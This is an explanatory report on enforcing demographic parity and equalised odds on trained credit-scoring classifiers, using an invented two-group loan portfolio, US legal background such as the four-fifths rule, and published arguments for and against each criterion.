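# Enforcing demographic parity and equalised odds on trained classifiers, and their use in credit scoring

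## Credit scores, thresholds and error rates

Demographic parity and equalised odds are statistical criteria for judging whether a classifier, a rule that sorts cases into categories, treats groups of people alike. A lender's classifier satisfies demographic parity if it approves the same share of every group, and equalised odds if its error rates are the same in every group. A developer can build either requirement into a model from the start or impose it on a finished model by changing only how the model's output is turned into a decision. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, set out a general method for doing the latter and illustrated it on American credit scores. Consumer lending suits this method because lenders already separate prediction from decision. A statistical model gives each applicant a score, and the lender then chooses how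 high the score must be for approval.

A protected attribute (A in formulas) is a characteristic, such as race, sex or age, that divides applicants into groups. The outcome, Y, is 1 for an applicant who repays and 0 for one who defaults. A group's repayment rate is the share of its members who would repay.

### From application to decision

The Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007) describes how a credit score is usually built from past loans. The developer collects accounts with known outcomes, including enough defaults (at least 1,500, by a rule of thumb). From credit records and application forms, the developer derives "characteristics", such as the share of a credit limit that the borrower is using, and divides each one into ranges, such as above 90%, 50% to 90%, and below 50%. A logistic regression, the standard statistical method for yes/no outcomes, estimates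 how much each range raises or lowers the log-odds of repayment, which is the logarithm of the ratio of accounts that repay to accounts that default. Each range is worth a fixed number of points, and an applicant's score is the sum of the points for the ranges they fall in.

The developer then tests the model on a hold-out sample, a set of accounts not used to estimate it, and drops characteristics that do not help there. A typical model of that period kept eight to fifteen characteristics. Finally, the developer rescales the result to make it easy to read. The most common version of the FICO score, the most widely used general-purpose score in the United States, runs from 300 to 850.

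A credit score ranks people by how likely they are to repay, but it can't predict with certainty whether any one of them will. Fair Isaac, the company behind FICO, found that about 40% of new accounts went seriously bad among people scoring below 520, against less than 1% among people scoring 760 or more. A lender has to set a threshold somewhere between those extremes. If R is the score and t is the threshold, the decision Ŷ is 1 (approve) when R > t and 0 (refuse) otherwise. Wattenberg, Viégas and Hardt call this a threshold classifier in *Attacking discrimination with smarter machine learning*. The Federal Reserve notes that there is no universal threshold, and that each lender picks its own to fit its business strategy. Many lenders also use score ranges to set interest rates, but demographic parity and equalised odds are easiest to state for the decision to approve or refuse.

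### Two kinds of mistake

A lender can refuse someone who would have repaid, or approve someone who defaults. Two rates keep track of how often each happens:

- The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of those who would repay that the lender approves. Whatever is missing from 1 is the share of good applicants that the lender turns away.
- The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of those who would default that the lender approves.

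"Positive" here means repayment. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan warn in *Classification*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness and machine learning, that models of loan default often label default as the positive class, which swaps the meanings of false positives and false negatives. Readers need to check which outcome each paper labels positive before comparing figures from different papers.

A lender loses the interest on one loan when it turns away a good applicant, but it can lose the principal when it approves a bad one. If a repaid loan earns G and a default loses L, then lending to someone who repays with probability p is profitable on average when pG > (1 − p)L, or p > L/(G + L). With G = 1 and L = 4, the break-even probability is 0.8.

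Two papers imply very different costs for a default relative to a missed good applicant. Hardt and colleagues worked backwards from a common cut-off for prime-rate loans, a FICO score of 620, at which 82% of people avoided default. A lender who breaks even at that score must regard a default as 82/18, or about 4.6, times as costly as a missed good applicant. In *Fairness in Credit Scoring*, Kozodoi, Jacob and Lessmann (2021) took the return on a repaid loan to be 26.64% of the principal. They assumed that after a default the lender loses nothing in 55% of cases, everything in 10%, and some fraction in the rest. The average loss is then 27.5% of the principal, only slightly more than a repaid loan earns.

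Part of the gap comes from the definition of default. Hardt and colleagues counted a person as defaulting if they defaulted on any account they held. At the cut-off, the chance of this was 18%, while the chance of default on an individual new loan was only about 2%. The cost ratio is therefore an assumption to check in every study that reports how fairness constraints affect profit.

The two kinds of error also harm borrowers unequally. Kozodoi and colleagues point out that a refused applicant who would have repaid misses a chance to improve their position, while an approved applicant who defaults ends up in debt and finds it harder to borrow again.

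### An invented portfolio with two groups

This report uses one invented portfolio to illustrate these quantities and each criterion and procedure that follows. Groups A and B have 1,000 applicants each. The lender already has a yes/no model. The lender earns 1 on a repaid loan, loses 4 on a default, and earns nothing on a refusal.

| | Group A | Group B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
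| Would repay | 800 | 500 | 1,300 |
| Would default | 200 | 500 | 700 |
| Repayment rate | 80% | 50% | 65% |
| TPR | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| FPR | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| Approved | 720 | 340 | 1,060 |
| of whom repay | 672 | 320 | 992 |
| of whom default | 48 | 20 | 68 |
| Refused, but would have repaid | 128 | 180 | 308 |
| Accuracy | 82.4% | 80.0% | 81.2% |
| Profit | 480 | 240 | 720 |

Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are correct, counting both approvals of people who repay and refusals of people who would have defaulted. It gives equal weight to approving someone who defaults and refusing someone who would have repaid, so higher accuracy does not always mean higher profit. Approving all 2,000 applicants would be correct 65% of the time but would make a loss of 1,500.

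The model is about equally accurate in the two groups, but the mix of errors differs. A person who would repay has an 84% chance of getting a loan in group A and a 64% chance in group B. A person who would default is six times as likely to get a loan in group A as in group B.

### Moving the threshold

A model that outputs only yes or no fixes one pair of error rates per group. A score offers a whole range of pairs, because the lender can move the threshold. Suppose, separately from the portfolio above, that a lender scores 100 people who would repay and 100 who would default:

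| Threshold | Repayers approved | Defaulters approved | (FPR, TPR) | Profit if a default loses 4 | Profit if a default loses 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 50 | 5 | (0.05, 0.50) | 30 | 45 |
| 650 | 80 | 20 | (0.20, 0.80) | 0 | 60 |
| 600 | 95 | 50 | (0.50, 0.95) | −105 | 45 |

When the lender lowers the threshold, it approves more repayers and more defaulters, so the point (FPR, TPR) moves up and to the right. Joining the points for every possible threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. It runs from (0, 0), where the lender refuses everyone, to (1, 1), where it approves everyone. A score with no predictive value gives the straight diagonal, and a better score gives a curve that bows further above it. The area under the curve, a common summary of a score's quality, equals the chance that a randomly chosen repayer has a higher score than a randomly chosen defaulter.

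The curve shows how well the score separates repayers from defaulters, but the best threshold also depends on the lender's gains and losses. Lowering the threshold from 700 to 650 in the table adds 30 repayers and 15 defaulters. If each repaid loan earns 1, this change loses 30 when each default costs 4 and gains 15 when each default costs 1. Every threshold involves a trade-off between the two rates, and only a more informative score can raise the curve itself.

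Each group has its own ROC curve, and these curves can differ because a score may predict repayment better in one group than in another. Even if two groups share a curve, a single threshold can put them at different points on it. In the two-group portfolio, group A is at (0.24, 0.84) and group B is at (0.04, 0.64). The yes/no output alone is not enough to determine whether these points lie on the same curve. If the lender had the underlying score, it could lower the threshold for group B to raise that group's TPR, but it would also approve more of the group's defaulters.

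### Why leaving the protected attribute out does not remove the gap

Hardt and colleagues judge that withholding the protected attribute from the model, which they call "fairness through unawareness", is ineffective because of redundant encodings, other features that together reveal the attribute even if none does so alone. For example, Barocas and colleagues describe visits to Pinterest, which had a small correlation with being female. The correlation was far too weak to identify anyone's sex by itself, but it was useful in combination with the rest of a browsing history.

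Features that each reveal little about a person's group can together reveal much more. Suppose two groups of equal size differ by a fifth of a standard deviation in the average of one feature, which has the same bell-shaped spread in each. Guessing a person's group from that feature succeeds about 54% of the time. With 100 such independent features, the success rate rises to about 84%. If the protected attribute helps to predict repayment, a classifier trained on enough such features can therefore recover most of its effect and make nearly the same decisions as one given the attribute. Gillis and Spiess's *Big Data and Discrimination*, which uses a simulation based on real mortgage data, argues that forbidding inputs does not ensure equal prices in lending and can even widen the gaps between groups.

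US law bars race and sex from credit scoring models, but average scores still differ by race. The best direct evidence comes from a 2007 study by the Federal Reserve. Credit records do not contain race, so the Federal Reserve matched 301,536 of them to demographic data from the Social Security Administration. When scores were expressed as ranks from 1 to 100, the averages were 54.8 for Asian people, 54.0 for non-Hispanic white people, 38.2 for Hispanic people and 25.6 for black people.

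To test whether proxies for race caused these gaps, Federal Reserve staff built their own scoring model and re-estimated it using only non-Hispanic white people. A characteristic that mattered only as a stand-in for race would lose its weight in that sample, but scores barely changed. The Federal Reserve concluded that the characteristics did not serve as proxies for race, ethnicity or sex, though length of credit history was partly a proxy for age.

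So a wide gap can remain without any redundant encoding when groups differ in characteristics that predict repayment. Adjusting for age, sex, marital status, estimated income and neighbourhood cut the gap between black and white people by more than half, and the gap between Hispanic and white people by about three quarters. The two findings can be reconciled. The Federal Reserve's model used 19 characteristics, all from credit records, and Barocas and colleagues expect redundant encodings mainly in large feature sets, allowing that small hand-picked ones may lack them. A test on 19 characteristics from 2003 is therefore weak evidence that a model with thousands of inputs has no redundant encodings. Whether or not a model has them, deleting the attribute leaves the groups with different approval rates and different error rates.

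### Data, training or outputs

If leaving out the attribute is not enough, a lender has to correct for group differences before, during or after training.

Pre-processing changes the data the model learns from. One such technique, reweighing, gives each training example a weight so that repayment is unrelated to group in the weighted data. In the two-group portfolio, people in group B who would repay are 25% of all applicants. If repayment were unrelated to group, they would be 32.5%, half of the overall repayment rate of 65%. Each therefore gets a weight of 32.5/25 = 1.3. The same calculation gives each defaulter in group B a weight of 0.7. Training then proceeds as usual.

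In-processing adds a fairness penalty or constraint to the training objective. Because training then takes both accuracy and fairness into account, it typically achieves the best trade-off between them, according to the review *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026). But it requires full access to the training process and the input data, and it produces a new model. Kozodoi and colleagues regard having to replace the model as a particular problem in credit, where changing a risk model may require regulatory approval and is expensive.

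Post-processing leaves the trained model unchanged and adjusts its scores, thresholds or final decisions. A lender can therefore keep a scorecard that has already passed validation and approval. A lender that buys its scores from an outside firm may have no other choice, since it cannot retrain a model it does not own. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) evaluates group-specific thresholds because they work with any classifier already in production. The lender needs past data on scores, groups and outcomes to set the new rule, but not the features used to compute the scores.

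Kozodoi and colleagues caution that post-processing is often less effective than the alternatives and may reduce accuracy substantially. *findr* (2026), which proposes a training-stage method for credit risk, argues that a lender's thresholds change with its capacity to lend, its appetite for risk and the demands of regulators, and that a correction that satisfies a criterion at one threshold may not satisfy it at another. A lender that post-processes would have to recompute the correction whenever it changed its credit policy. Hardt and colleagues recommend their own post-processing procedure only when investing in better features and more data is no longer an option. Thresholds that differ by group also require the lender to know each applicant's group when it decides, which the law may not allow.

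## Demographic parity, or equal approval rates

Demographic parity is easy to check on a lender's decisions, because the check needs only each applicant's group and whether the lender approved them. It does not matter who repaid. For two groups, the requirement is

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | group A) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | group B),

which makes the decision statistically independent of the protected attribute. The survey *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) lists other names for the same condition, including statistical parity, independence and equal acceptance rate.

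### Difference, ratio and conditional parity

Approval rates are almost never exactly equal, so researchers measure how far apart they are, either by subtracting one rate from the other or by dividing the lower rate by the higher. In the two-group portfolio, the lender approves 72% of group A and 34% of group B, so the difference is 38 percentage points and the ratio is 34/72, or 0.47. At parity, the difference is 0 and the ratio is 1.

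The difference and the ratio between approval rates can rank lenders differently. A lender that approves 10% of one group and 8% of another has the same ratio, 0.8, as one that approves 90% and 72%, but the differences are 2 and 18 percentage points. The ratio also depends on whether it is calculated from approvals or refusals. If a lender approves 90% of one group and 80% of another, the approval ratio is 0.89, but the lender refuses people in the second group twice as often.

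Conditional demographic parity compares approval rates only among applicants who are alike in a characteristic the lender may legitimately consider, such as credit history. Suppose the lender approves 90% of people with long credit histories and 10% of people with short ones, whichever group they belong to. If 77.5% of group A and 30% of group B have long histories, the overall approval rates are still 72% and 34%, but conditional parity holds exactly. This is reassuring only if credit history is a fair reason for the gap. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues, 2026) treats that question as a value judgement, and warns that conditioning on a proxy for the protected attribute may hide the disparity.

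### From biased labels to disparate impact

Calders, Kamiran and Pechenizkiy gave an early version of the criterion in *Building classifiers with independency constraints* (2009). They addressed training data in which an attribute and the outcome are linked for no good reason, for instance because a biased decision process produced the data. A model trained on such data carries the link into its predictions. They therefore looked for an accurate model whose predictions are independent of the attribute, and reweighing, described above, was one of their methods.

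Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, extended the definition to decisions with more than two outcomes, such as which of several credit card offers to show a visitor. Their measure is half the sum of the absolute differences between the groups' chances of each outcome. For a yes/no decision, this equals the difference in approval rates. They also showed that under exact parity, knowing someone's outcome doesn't help you guess their group. In the two-group portfolio, which lacks parity, 720 of the 1,060 approved applicants are in group A, so learning that someone got a loan raises the chance that they belong to group A from 50% to 68%. Dwork and colleagues discussed parity mainly to argue that it is inadequate by itself. They preferred individual fairness, the principle that a classifier should treat similar people similarly.

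*Certifying and removing disparate impact* (Feldman, Friedler and colleagues, 2014) connected the ratio to American law. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, a neutral rule can be unlawful if it harms one group more without sufficient justification. The doctrine dates from *Griggs v. Duke Power*, in which the Supreme Court stopped a company from using intelligence tests and high school diplomas in hiring. Feldman and colleagues defined a data set as having disparate impact if the approval ratio is 0.8 or less.

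They also proved a link between this ratio and redundant encodings. Suppose someone guesses applicants' groups from the lender's decisions alone, by assuming that every approved person is in group A and every refused person is in group B. In the portfolio, the guess is wrong for 28% of group A and 34% of group B, an average error of 31%. If a lender approves a share β of the disadvantaged group and the ratio is exactly 0.8, it approves 1.25β of the other group, and the average error is (β + 1 − 1.25β)/2, or ½ − β/8. For the same β, a lower ratio makes the guess more accurate. So if nobody can guess group from the applicants' features with an average error of ½ − β/8 or less, no rule that uses only those features and approves a share β of the disadvantaged group can have disparate impact in this sense.

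### The four-fifths rule

The figure of 0.8 comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which US federal agencies apply to hiring and promotion. *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2022) reprints the wording, which says that agencies will "generally" regard a selection rate for a race, sex or ethnic group as evidence of adverse impact if it is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate. A smaller gap may still count if it is significant both statistically and practically. A larger gap may not count if the numbers are small. For example, an employer that hires four of five men and three of five women has a ratio of 0.75, but hiring one more woman would make the rates equal.

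A selection procedure that has an adverse impact can still be legal. Under Title VII, the US law against job discrimination, an employer can defend the procedure by proving that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Feldman and colleagues acknowledge this defence and note that their definition ignores statistical significance. Other papers use the four-fifths rule with fewer caveats. For example, *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) calls it the dominant US legal test for adverse impact and treats any ratio below 0.80 as a failure.

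The rule may soon be removed from federal employment guidance. On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, planned to rescind their interpretive parts in November 2026, with effect from January 2027, according to the National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026). The rescission would not change the statute. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that a proposal to rescind the commission's decades-old hiring guidelines has gone to the White House for review.

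These guidelines cover the selection of employees, not borrowers. A credit study that treats a ratio of 0.8 as a pass is using an employment convention, so its result is weak evidence of whether a lender has complied with credit law.

### The case for equal approval rates

The main argument for demographic parity when repayment rates differ between groups is that recorded outcomes may reflect past injustice, so equal treatment should not depend on equal records. *Machine learning fairness notions* recommends parity where flawed or biased measurement makes the outcome data untrustworthy. A model that reproduces the flaw will appear more accurate when tested against such data. Feldman and colleagues therefore suggest that lower accuracy may be desirable if the original accuracy came from past discrimination.

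How well this argument works in lending depends on how the injustice entered the data. A default is an event rather than a judgement, so it leaves less room for prejudice than a manager's rating of an employee. But lenders observe repayment only among people they approved, and a borrower whom an earlier lender overcharged had a harder loan to repay. In these cases the records may misstate how likely members of a group are to repay a new loan on ordinary terms, and better measurement would help.

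The records can also be accurate. If past discrimination left a group with lower incomes and less savings, its members may really default more often. The argument for parity is then that it is unjust to make people go without credit until the effects of earlier exclusion wear off. Loan data can't settle that argument, but they are relevant to it, because loans that end in default can leave borrowers worse off.

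Dwork and colleagues grant that parity also has the advantage of neutralising redundant encodings. A lender that has to approve the same share of every group can't use proxies for race to lower one group's approval rate. They also describe a rationale for affirmative action that supports comparing people by their rank within their group. If unequal access to resources has kept some people from developing their potential, a top-ranked member of a disadvantaged group may have more in common with top-ranked members of another group than with people with the same raw score.

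### Careful selection in one group, careless in the other

Demographic parity requires a lender to approve the same share of each group, but doesn't specify which applicants to approve. Hardt and colleagues object that a lender could therefore accept qualified applicants in one group and unqualified applicants in another. Suppose the lender in the two-group portfolio uses its model to pick 34% of group A and a lottery to pick 34% of group B. This satisfies parity, but half of the 340 people picked from group B default, and the lender loses 510 on that group instead of earning 240.

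Dwork and colleagues call the deliberate version of this a self-fulfilling prophecy, in which an organisation chooses unqualified members of a group to build a case against the group later. They consider this senseless, but say something similar apparently happens in hiring, where some firms interview enough minority candidates to pass an audit but take less care to find the best ones. A lender has more reason to avoid this than an interviewing firm, since every bad loan costs it money. The accidental version is more plausible in credit. Hardt and colleagues point out that careless selection can arise naturally when a lender has little or no training data on a group. Parity doesn't cause this problem, but an audit of approval rates won't detect it, whereas a comparison of error rates would.

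Dwork and colleagues give two more ways for parity to hold while individuals are treated unfairly. If one culture steers its most talented students into engineering and another steers them into finance, a recruiter who looks for economists in both will miss the most talented people in the first. Parity between two groups also does not guarantee parity between their subgroups. Suppose 100 people apply from each combination of two races and two sexes, and a lender approves all the black men and white women but none of the black women or white men. It has still approved half of each race and half of each sex. Grazioso and colleagues describe a remedy from Kearns and colleagues, which requires parity across a family of subgroups and gives small subgroups less weight because their rates are hard to estimate reliably.

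One reply to the charge of careless selection is to add a rule about who gets approved within each group. Dwork and colleagues propose keeping parity but also requiring the classifier to treat similar members of the same group similarly. Their procedure matches each member of the disadvantaged group to members of the other group, then treats each person as their counterparts are treated. The matches are chosen to be as similar as possible overall while covering the other group evenly. *On the (In)Compatibility between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness* (2024) also adds individual fairness as a constraint on parity.

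The lender generally can't also treat similar people alike across groups. If nearly all members of a minority have low credit scores, and the lender has to treat everyone with a low score alike, it can reach parity only by treating people with high and low scores the same. So this reply allows careful selection within each group but gives up some similarity of treatment between groups.

Post-processing normally selects the highest-scoring applicants in each group, so its selection is already fairly careful. If the score predicts repayment poorly in one group, the lender needs better data on that group, because changing the threshold won't make the score more accurate.

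### Why a perfect predictor can fail

Hardt and colleagues' other objection is that demographic parity can forbid a lender from approving exactly the people who will repay. In the two-group portfolio, a lender that knew who would repay would approve 800 people in group A and 500 in group B, and earn 1,300. These approval rates violate parity and also fall short of the four-fifths ratio, since 50/80 is 0.625. Under exact parity, the lender's most profitable option is to approve 500 people in each group. It would then refuse 300 people in group A who would certainly repay, and its profit would fall to 1,000.

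The objection holds even though no lender has perfect foresight. With repayment rates of 80% and 50%, a rule that satisfies parity must get at least 15% of decisions wrong, however good the score becomes. Equalised odds imposes no such minimum error rate. A useful classifier can't satisfy both criteria when repayment rates differ.

If every group repaid at the same rate, a perfect predictor would satisfy parity and the objection would no longer apply. The Federal Reserve found wide racial gaps in average credit scores, so equal repayment rates are unlikely across US lending as a whole, though a particular lender's applicants may differ from the population.

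Hardt and colleagues also assume that the actual outcome is a fair standard, and say that a predictor which matches it "can hardly be considered discriminatory". Defenders of parity can dispute this where the records are biased, because a perfect predictor would reproduce the bias. Their objection is weaker when the extra borrowers approved under parity really would default. Grazioso and colleagues give a similar example from medicine, where clinicians do not want a test to diagnose an illness equally often in men and women if one sex has it more often.

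Conditional parity partly avoids this problem. If a legitimate factor such as income accounted for the whole difference in repayment, a perfect predictor would satisfy the conditional criterion. The lender would then have to show that the factor is legitimate and not a proxy for group membership.

### Setting thresholds at the same percentile

A lender that scores applicants can enforce demographic parity by choosing one approval rate, r, and approving the highest-scoring fraction r of each group. If r is 40%, each group's threshold is its own 60th percentile, with a random draw to break ties. Setting these thresholds doesn't require repayment data, but finding the most profitable r does.

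Let p_A and p_B be the repayment probabilities of applicants right at the two thresholds. If the lender raises r slightly, it approves a few more people in each group. With equally large groups, a gain of G on a repaid loan and a loss of L on a default, the change in profit is proportional to

[p_A·G − (1 − p_A)·L] + [p_B·G − (1 − p_B)·L].

At the most profitable rate, this sum is zero, so the average of p_A and p_B equals L/(G + L), the break-even probability. Without parity, the lender would stop at the break-even probability in each group, which is 80% when G = 1 and L = 4. Under parity, it might stop at 90% in group A and 70% in group B. It would then refuse people in group A who have an 85% chance of repaying, and approve people in group B on whom it expects to lose money.

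Texas's Top 10% Rule, which Feldman and colleagues discuss, is a percentile rule of this kind. It admits the top tenth of every high school class to the University of Texas. The rule groups applicants by school, which correlates with race, rather than by race itself.

### Repairing the score by quantile matching

A lender can also change the score so that a single threshold produces equal approval rates, instead of setting separate thresholds. In quantile matching, each applicant keeps their percentile within their group and receives the score found at that percentile in a common distribution. Feldman and colleagues designed the method for a model's input features, but it works equally well on a finished score.

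Write F_a(s) for the share of group a that scores s or less, and F_a⁻¹(u) for the score at percentile u of that group. If w_A and w_B are the groups' shares of all applicants, the repaired score of someone in group a is

s* = w_A·F_A⁻¹(u) + w_B·F_B⁻¹(u), where u = F_a(s).

The repaired scores follow the Wasserstein barycentre of the two groups' distributions. The Wasserstein distance measures how far scores must move to turn one distribution into another, and the barycentre is the distribution that minimises the weighted average of the squared distances to the groups' distributions. Feldman and colleagues use a median of the groups' scores at each percentile instead of a weighted average. For two equally large groups, both methods can use the midpoint between the two groups' scores.

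Their illustration uses invented test scores. Men average 400 with a standard deviation of 50, and women average 550 with a standard deviation of 100. The repair works as follows for a man who scored 500:

- His score is two standard deviations above the male average, at about the 98th percentile.
- A woman at the same percentile scored 750.
- The midpoint of 500 and 750 is 625, so both of them receive 625.

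A woman who also scored 500 is half a standard deviation below the female average. A man at her percentile scored 375, and her repaired score is 437.5. Two people with the same original score are now 187.5 points apart. *On the (In)Compatibility between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness* warns that post-processing for parity can violate individual fairness in this way.

Feldman and colleagues also allow a partial repair, which moves each score only part of the way to its fully repaired value. A half repair would change the man's score to 562.5. Partial repair keeps more of the original information but leaves some of the gap between the groups.

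Full quantile matching produces parity at every cut-off, so a lender can change its cut-off without recomputing the repair as long as the mix of applicants stays the same. But a repaired score no longer corresponds to the same repayment probability in every group, so a lender would still need the original score to set interest rates or estimate losses.

### Which group's approval rate moves

Neither method sets the common approval rate, so the lender could refuse more people in group A, approve more people in group B, or do both. The model for the two-group portfolio gives only yes/no decisions, with no underlying score, so the lender has to choose at random whose decisions to change.

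| | Original model | Parity, highest profit | Parity, highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rate, group A | 72% | 34% | 72% |
| Approval rate, group B | 34% | 34% | 72% |
| TPR, group A | 0.84 | 0.40 | 0.84 |
| TPR, group B | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| FPR, group A | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.24 |
| FPR, group B | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.59 |
| Accuracy | 81.2% | 64.7% | 72.6% |
| Profit | 720 | 467 | −282 |

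The lender can close the gap by refusing 380 of the group A applicants the model approves, or by approving 380 of the group B applicants it refuses. In group A, 93% of approved applicants repay and the lender earns about 0.67 on each approval, so refusing 380 costs it about 253. In group B, only 27% of refused applicants would repay. Approving one loses about 2.64 on average, so approving 380 costs about 1,002. A lender that maximises profit therefore refuses the 380 applicants in group A. Group B gets no extra loans, and about 355 people in group A who would have repaid lose theirs.

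A lender that maximises accuracy does the opposite and raises group B's approval rate to 72%. Refusing someone in group A whom the model approved is usually a mistake, and lowers the expected number of correct decisions by 0.87. Approving someone in group B whom the model refused lowers it by only 0.45. Borrowers repay about 104 of the additional loans and default on about 276.

The two objectives differ because accuracy ignores the lender's heavier loss on a default. In this portfolio, the lender's best way to equalise approval rates changes when a default costs about 1.5 times what a repaid loan earns. The lender would approve fewer applicants from group A at Hardt and colleagues' cost ratio of about 4.6, but more from group B at Kozodoi and colleagues' ratio of just over 1.

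A lender with a full score could reduce these costs by refusing the lowest-ranked applicants it had approved in group A, or approving the highest-ranked applicants it had refused in group B. But Hardt and colleagues found on real FICO scores that parity still reduced profit more than equalised odds did. Relaxing the requirement also reduces the costs. If the lender in the portfolio only had to reach a ratio of 0.8, it would profit most by approving 42.5% of group A and 34% of group B, for a profit of about 523. It would still meet the target entirely by refusing people in group A. A regulator that wants group B to receive more loans would have to require that separately, for example by setting a minimum approval rate.

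## Equalised odds and equal opportunity, or equal error rates

Demographic parity counts approvals without asking who repays. Hardt and colleagues proposed two criteria in its place, both of which compare people who have the same outcome but belong to different groups. A lender satisfies equalised odds if people who would repay have the same chance of approval in every group, and people who would default also have the same chance in every group. For two groups, the requirement is

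Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, group A) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, group B), for both y = 1 and y = 0.

The condition for y = 1 makes the true positive rates equal, and the condition for y = 0 makes the false positive rates equal. Equal opportunity requires only the condition for y = 1. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) lists other names for equalised odds, including disparate mistreatment and conditional procedure accuracy equality. It uses the term "predictive equality" when only the false positive rates are required to be equal.

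The lender in the two-group portfolio fails both criteria, because its TPR and FPR are both higher in group A. If it had a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.2 in both groups, it would satisfy both criteria and still approve 68% of group A and 50% of group B, because a larger share of group A would repay. Equalised odds allows approval rates to differ between groups, but only because repayment rates differ.

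For a score, equalised odds requires that the distribution of scores among people who would repay is the same in every group, and that the distribution among people who would default is also the same in every group. The groups then share one ROC curve, and any single threshold puts them at the same point on it, so a lender can move the threshold without violating equalised odds. If a score doesn't meet this requirement, the lender can still reach equalised odds by setting thresholds separately for each group and sometimes deciding some applications by a random draw.

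Both criteria require that people who would repay are approved at the same rate in every group. Equalised odds requires the same for people who would default. These rates are averages, so a lender could meet both criteria while approving every repayer with a long credit history and none with a short one, as long as the averages match across groups. The criteria also set no minimum approval rate, so a lender that refuses everyone satisfies both, with a TPR and an FPR of zero in every group. Unlike demographic parity, neither can be checked until the loans have been repaid or have defaulted, and even then the lender doesn't know whether the people it refused would have repaid.

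### The argument for equal error rates

Hardt and colleagues' argument has three premises, about perfect prediction, about incentives and about who pays for uncertainty.

A perfect predictor has a TPR of 1 and an FPR of 0 in every group, so equalised odds, unlike demographic parity, always allows it. A nearly perfect predictor comes close to satisfying equalised odds. If the lender wrongly refuses at most 1% of repayers and wrongly approves at most 1% of defaulters in each group, neither the TPR nor the FPR can differ between groups by more than one percentage point.

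One argument for equalised odds is that it gives lenders a reason to predict well in every group. Suppose a group makes up 2% of applicants and the lender's score works badly for it. A lender that only maximises profit has little reason to collect better data on the group, since at most 2% of its decisions would improve. Under equalised odds, the lender must match its error rates for the other 98% to those it can achieve for the small group, so better data on the small group raises profits across the whole portfolio. Equal opportunity creates a weaker incentive, because the lender can still use its better predictions to screen out defaulters in the other groups.

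The third premise is that the lender, rather than the applicant, should bear the losses caused by uncertainty. When a lender can't tell which members of a group will repay, it refuses many who would, and those applicants can do nothing to improve its model. Having to equalise error rates shifts some of the loss to the lender, which Hardt and colleagues consider reasonable because the lender can invest in a better model.

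The perfect-prediction premise follows from arithmetic, but the other two are open to dispute. A lender can pass much of the cost of uncertainty on to other applicants. In the two-group portfolio, the cheapest way to equalise true positive rates is to refuse about 171 people in group A whom the model approves, about 160 of whom would have repaid. A conference reviewer of Hardt and colleagues' paper raised a similar worry, that a lender able to predict perfectly for some groups could not use that ability under equalised odds, because it would have to match its accuracy in the group that is hardest to predict.

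Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, challenge the incentive premise with data on defendants awaiting trial in Broward County, Florida. They predicted arrests for violent crime and assumed that a judge would detain anyone with an estimated risk above 25%. Among people who would not go on to be arrested, the judge would detain a larger share of black defendants than of white defendants. In lending, this corresponds to refusing a larger share of one group's repayers. Yet the predictions were no worse for black defendants, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.76, compared with 0.75 for white defendants.

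Corbett-Davies and Goel then deliberately made the predictions for black defendants worse, by merging low-risk and high-risk people and giving them all the average risk. The gap in wrongful detentions closed when the area under the curve had fallen to 0.57, barely better than chance. So a decision-maker can sometimes equalise one error rate by discarding information. This objection is strongest against rules that equalise a single rate, such as equal opportunity. Under equalised odds, worse predictions in one group also limit the pairs of error rates that a lender can reach in every other group, so it is harder for the lender to evade the incentive to predict well.

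### Two causal stories with identical data

Hardt and colleagues call a criterion oblivious if it depends only on the joint distribution of the prediction, the outcome and the protected attribute. An auditor can apply such a criterion without knowing which features the model uses, what they mean or how the model combines them. This is useful because lenders and scoring firms often keep their models secret. Ignoring these details is also a serious limitation, as Hardt and colleagues show with two invented scenarios.

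Both scenarios have two groups of equal size. In the high-repayment group 88% of people repay, and in the low-repayment group 12% do. In the formulas, A is 1 for the high-repayment group and −1 for the low-repayment group. Y is 1 for repayment and, in this example only, −1 for default.

In Scenario I, the lender has two features. X₁ reveals an applicant's group but has no bearing on repayment within a group. Hardt and colleagues give the language spoken at home and a great-great-grandfather's profession as examples. X₂ describes the applicant's own financial activity and equals Y plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1, so it is related to group only through repayment. The most accurate score is R* = X₁ + X₂, where X₁ = A, and the probability of repayment at that score is 1/(1 + e^(−2R*)). If two applicants from different groups both have X₂ = 0.5, the one in the high-repayment group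 scores 1.5 and has a 95% chance of repayment, while the one in the low-repayment group scores −0.5 and has a 27% chance. Scoring them differently looks like profiling. Using X₂ alone seems fairer, and it satisfies equalised odds.

In Scenario II, the lender has one feature, X₃, which stands for wealth. Repayment depends only on wealth, so equally wealthy people are equally likely to repay whatever their group. One group repays more often because it is richer. The most accurate score is R* = X₃, and two applicants from different groups who both have X₃ = 0.5 each have a 73% chance of repaying. Few people would call this profiling, but the score fails equalised odds. The best score that satisfies it is X₃ − A, which lowers every score in the richer group and raises every score in the poorer one. The applicant from the richer group now scores −0.5 and the applicant from the poorer group scores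 1.5. Hardt and colleagues call this "corrective discrimination".

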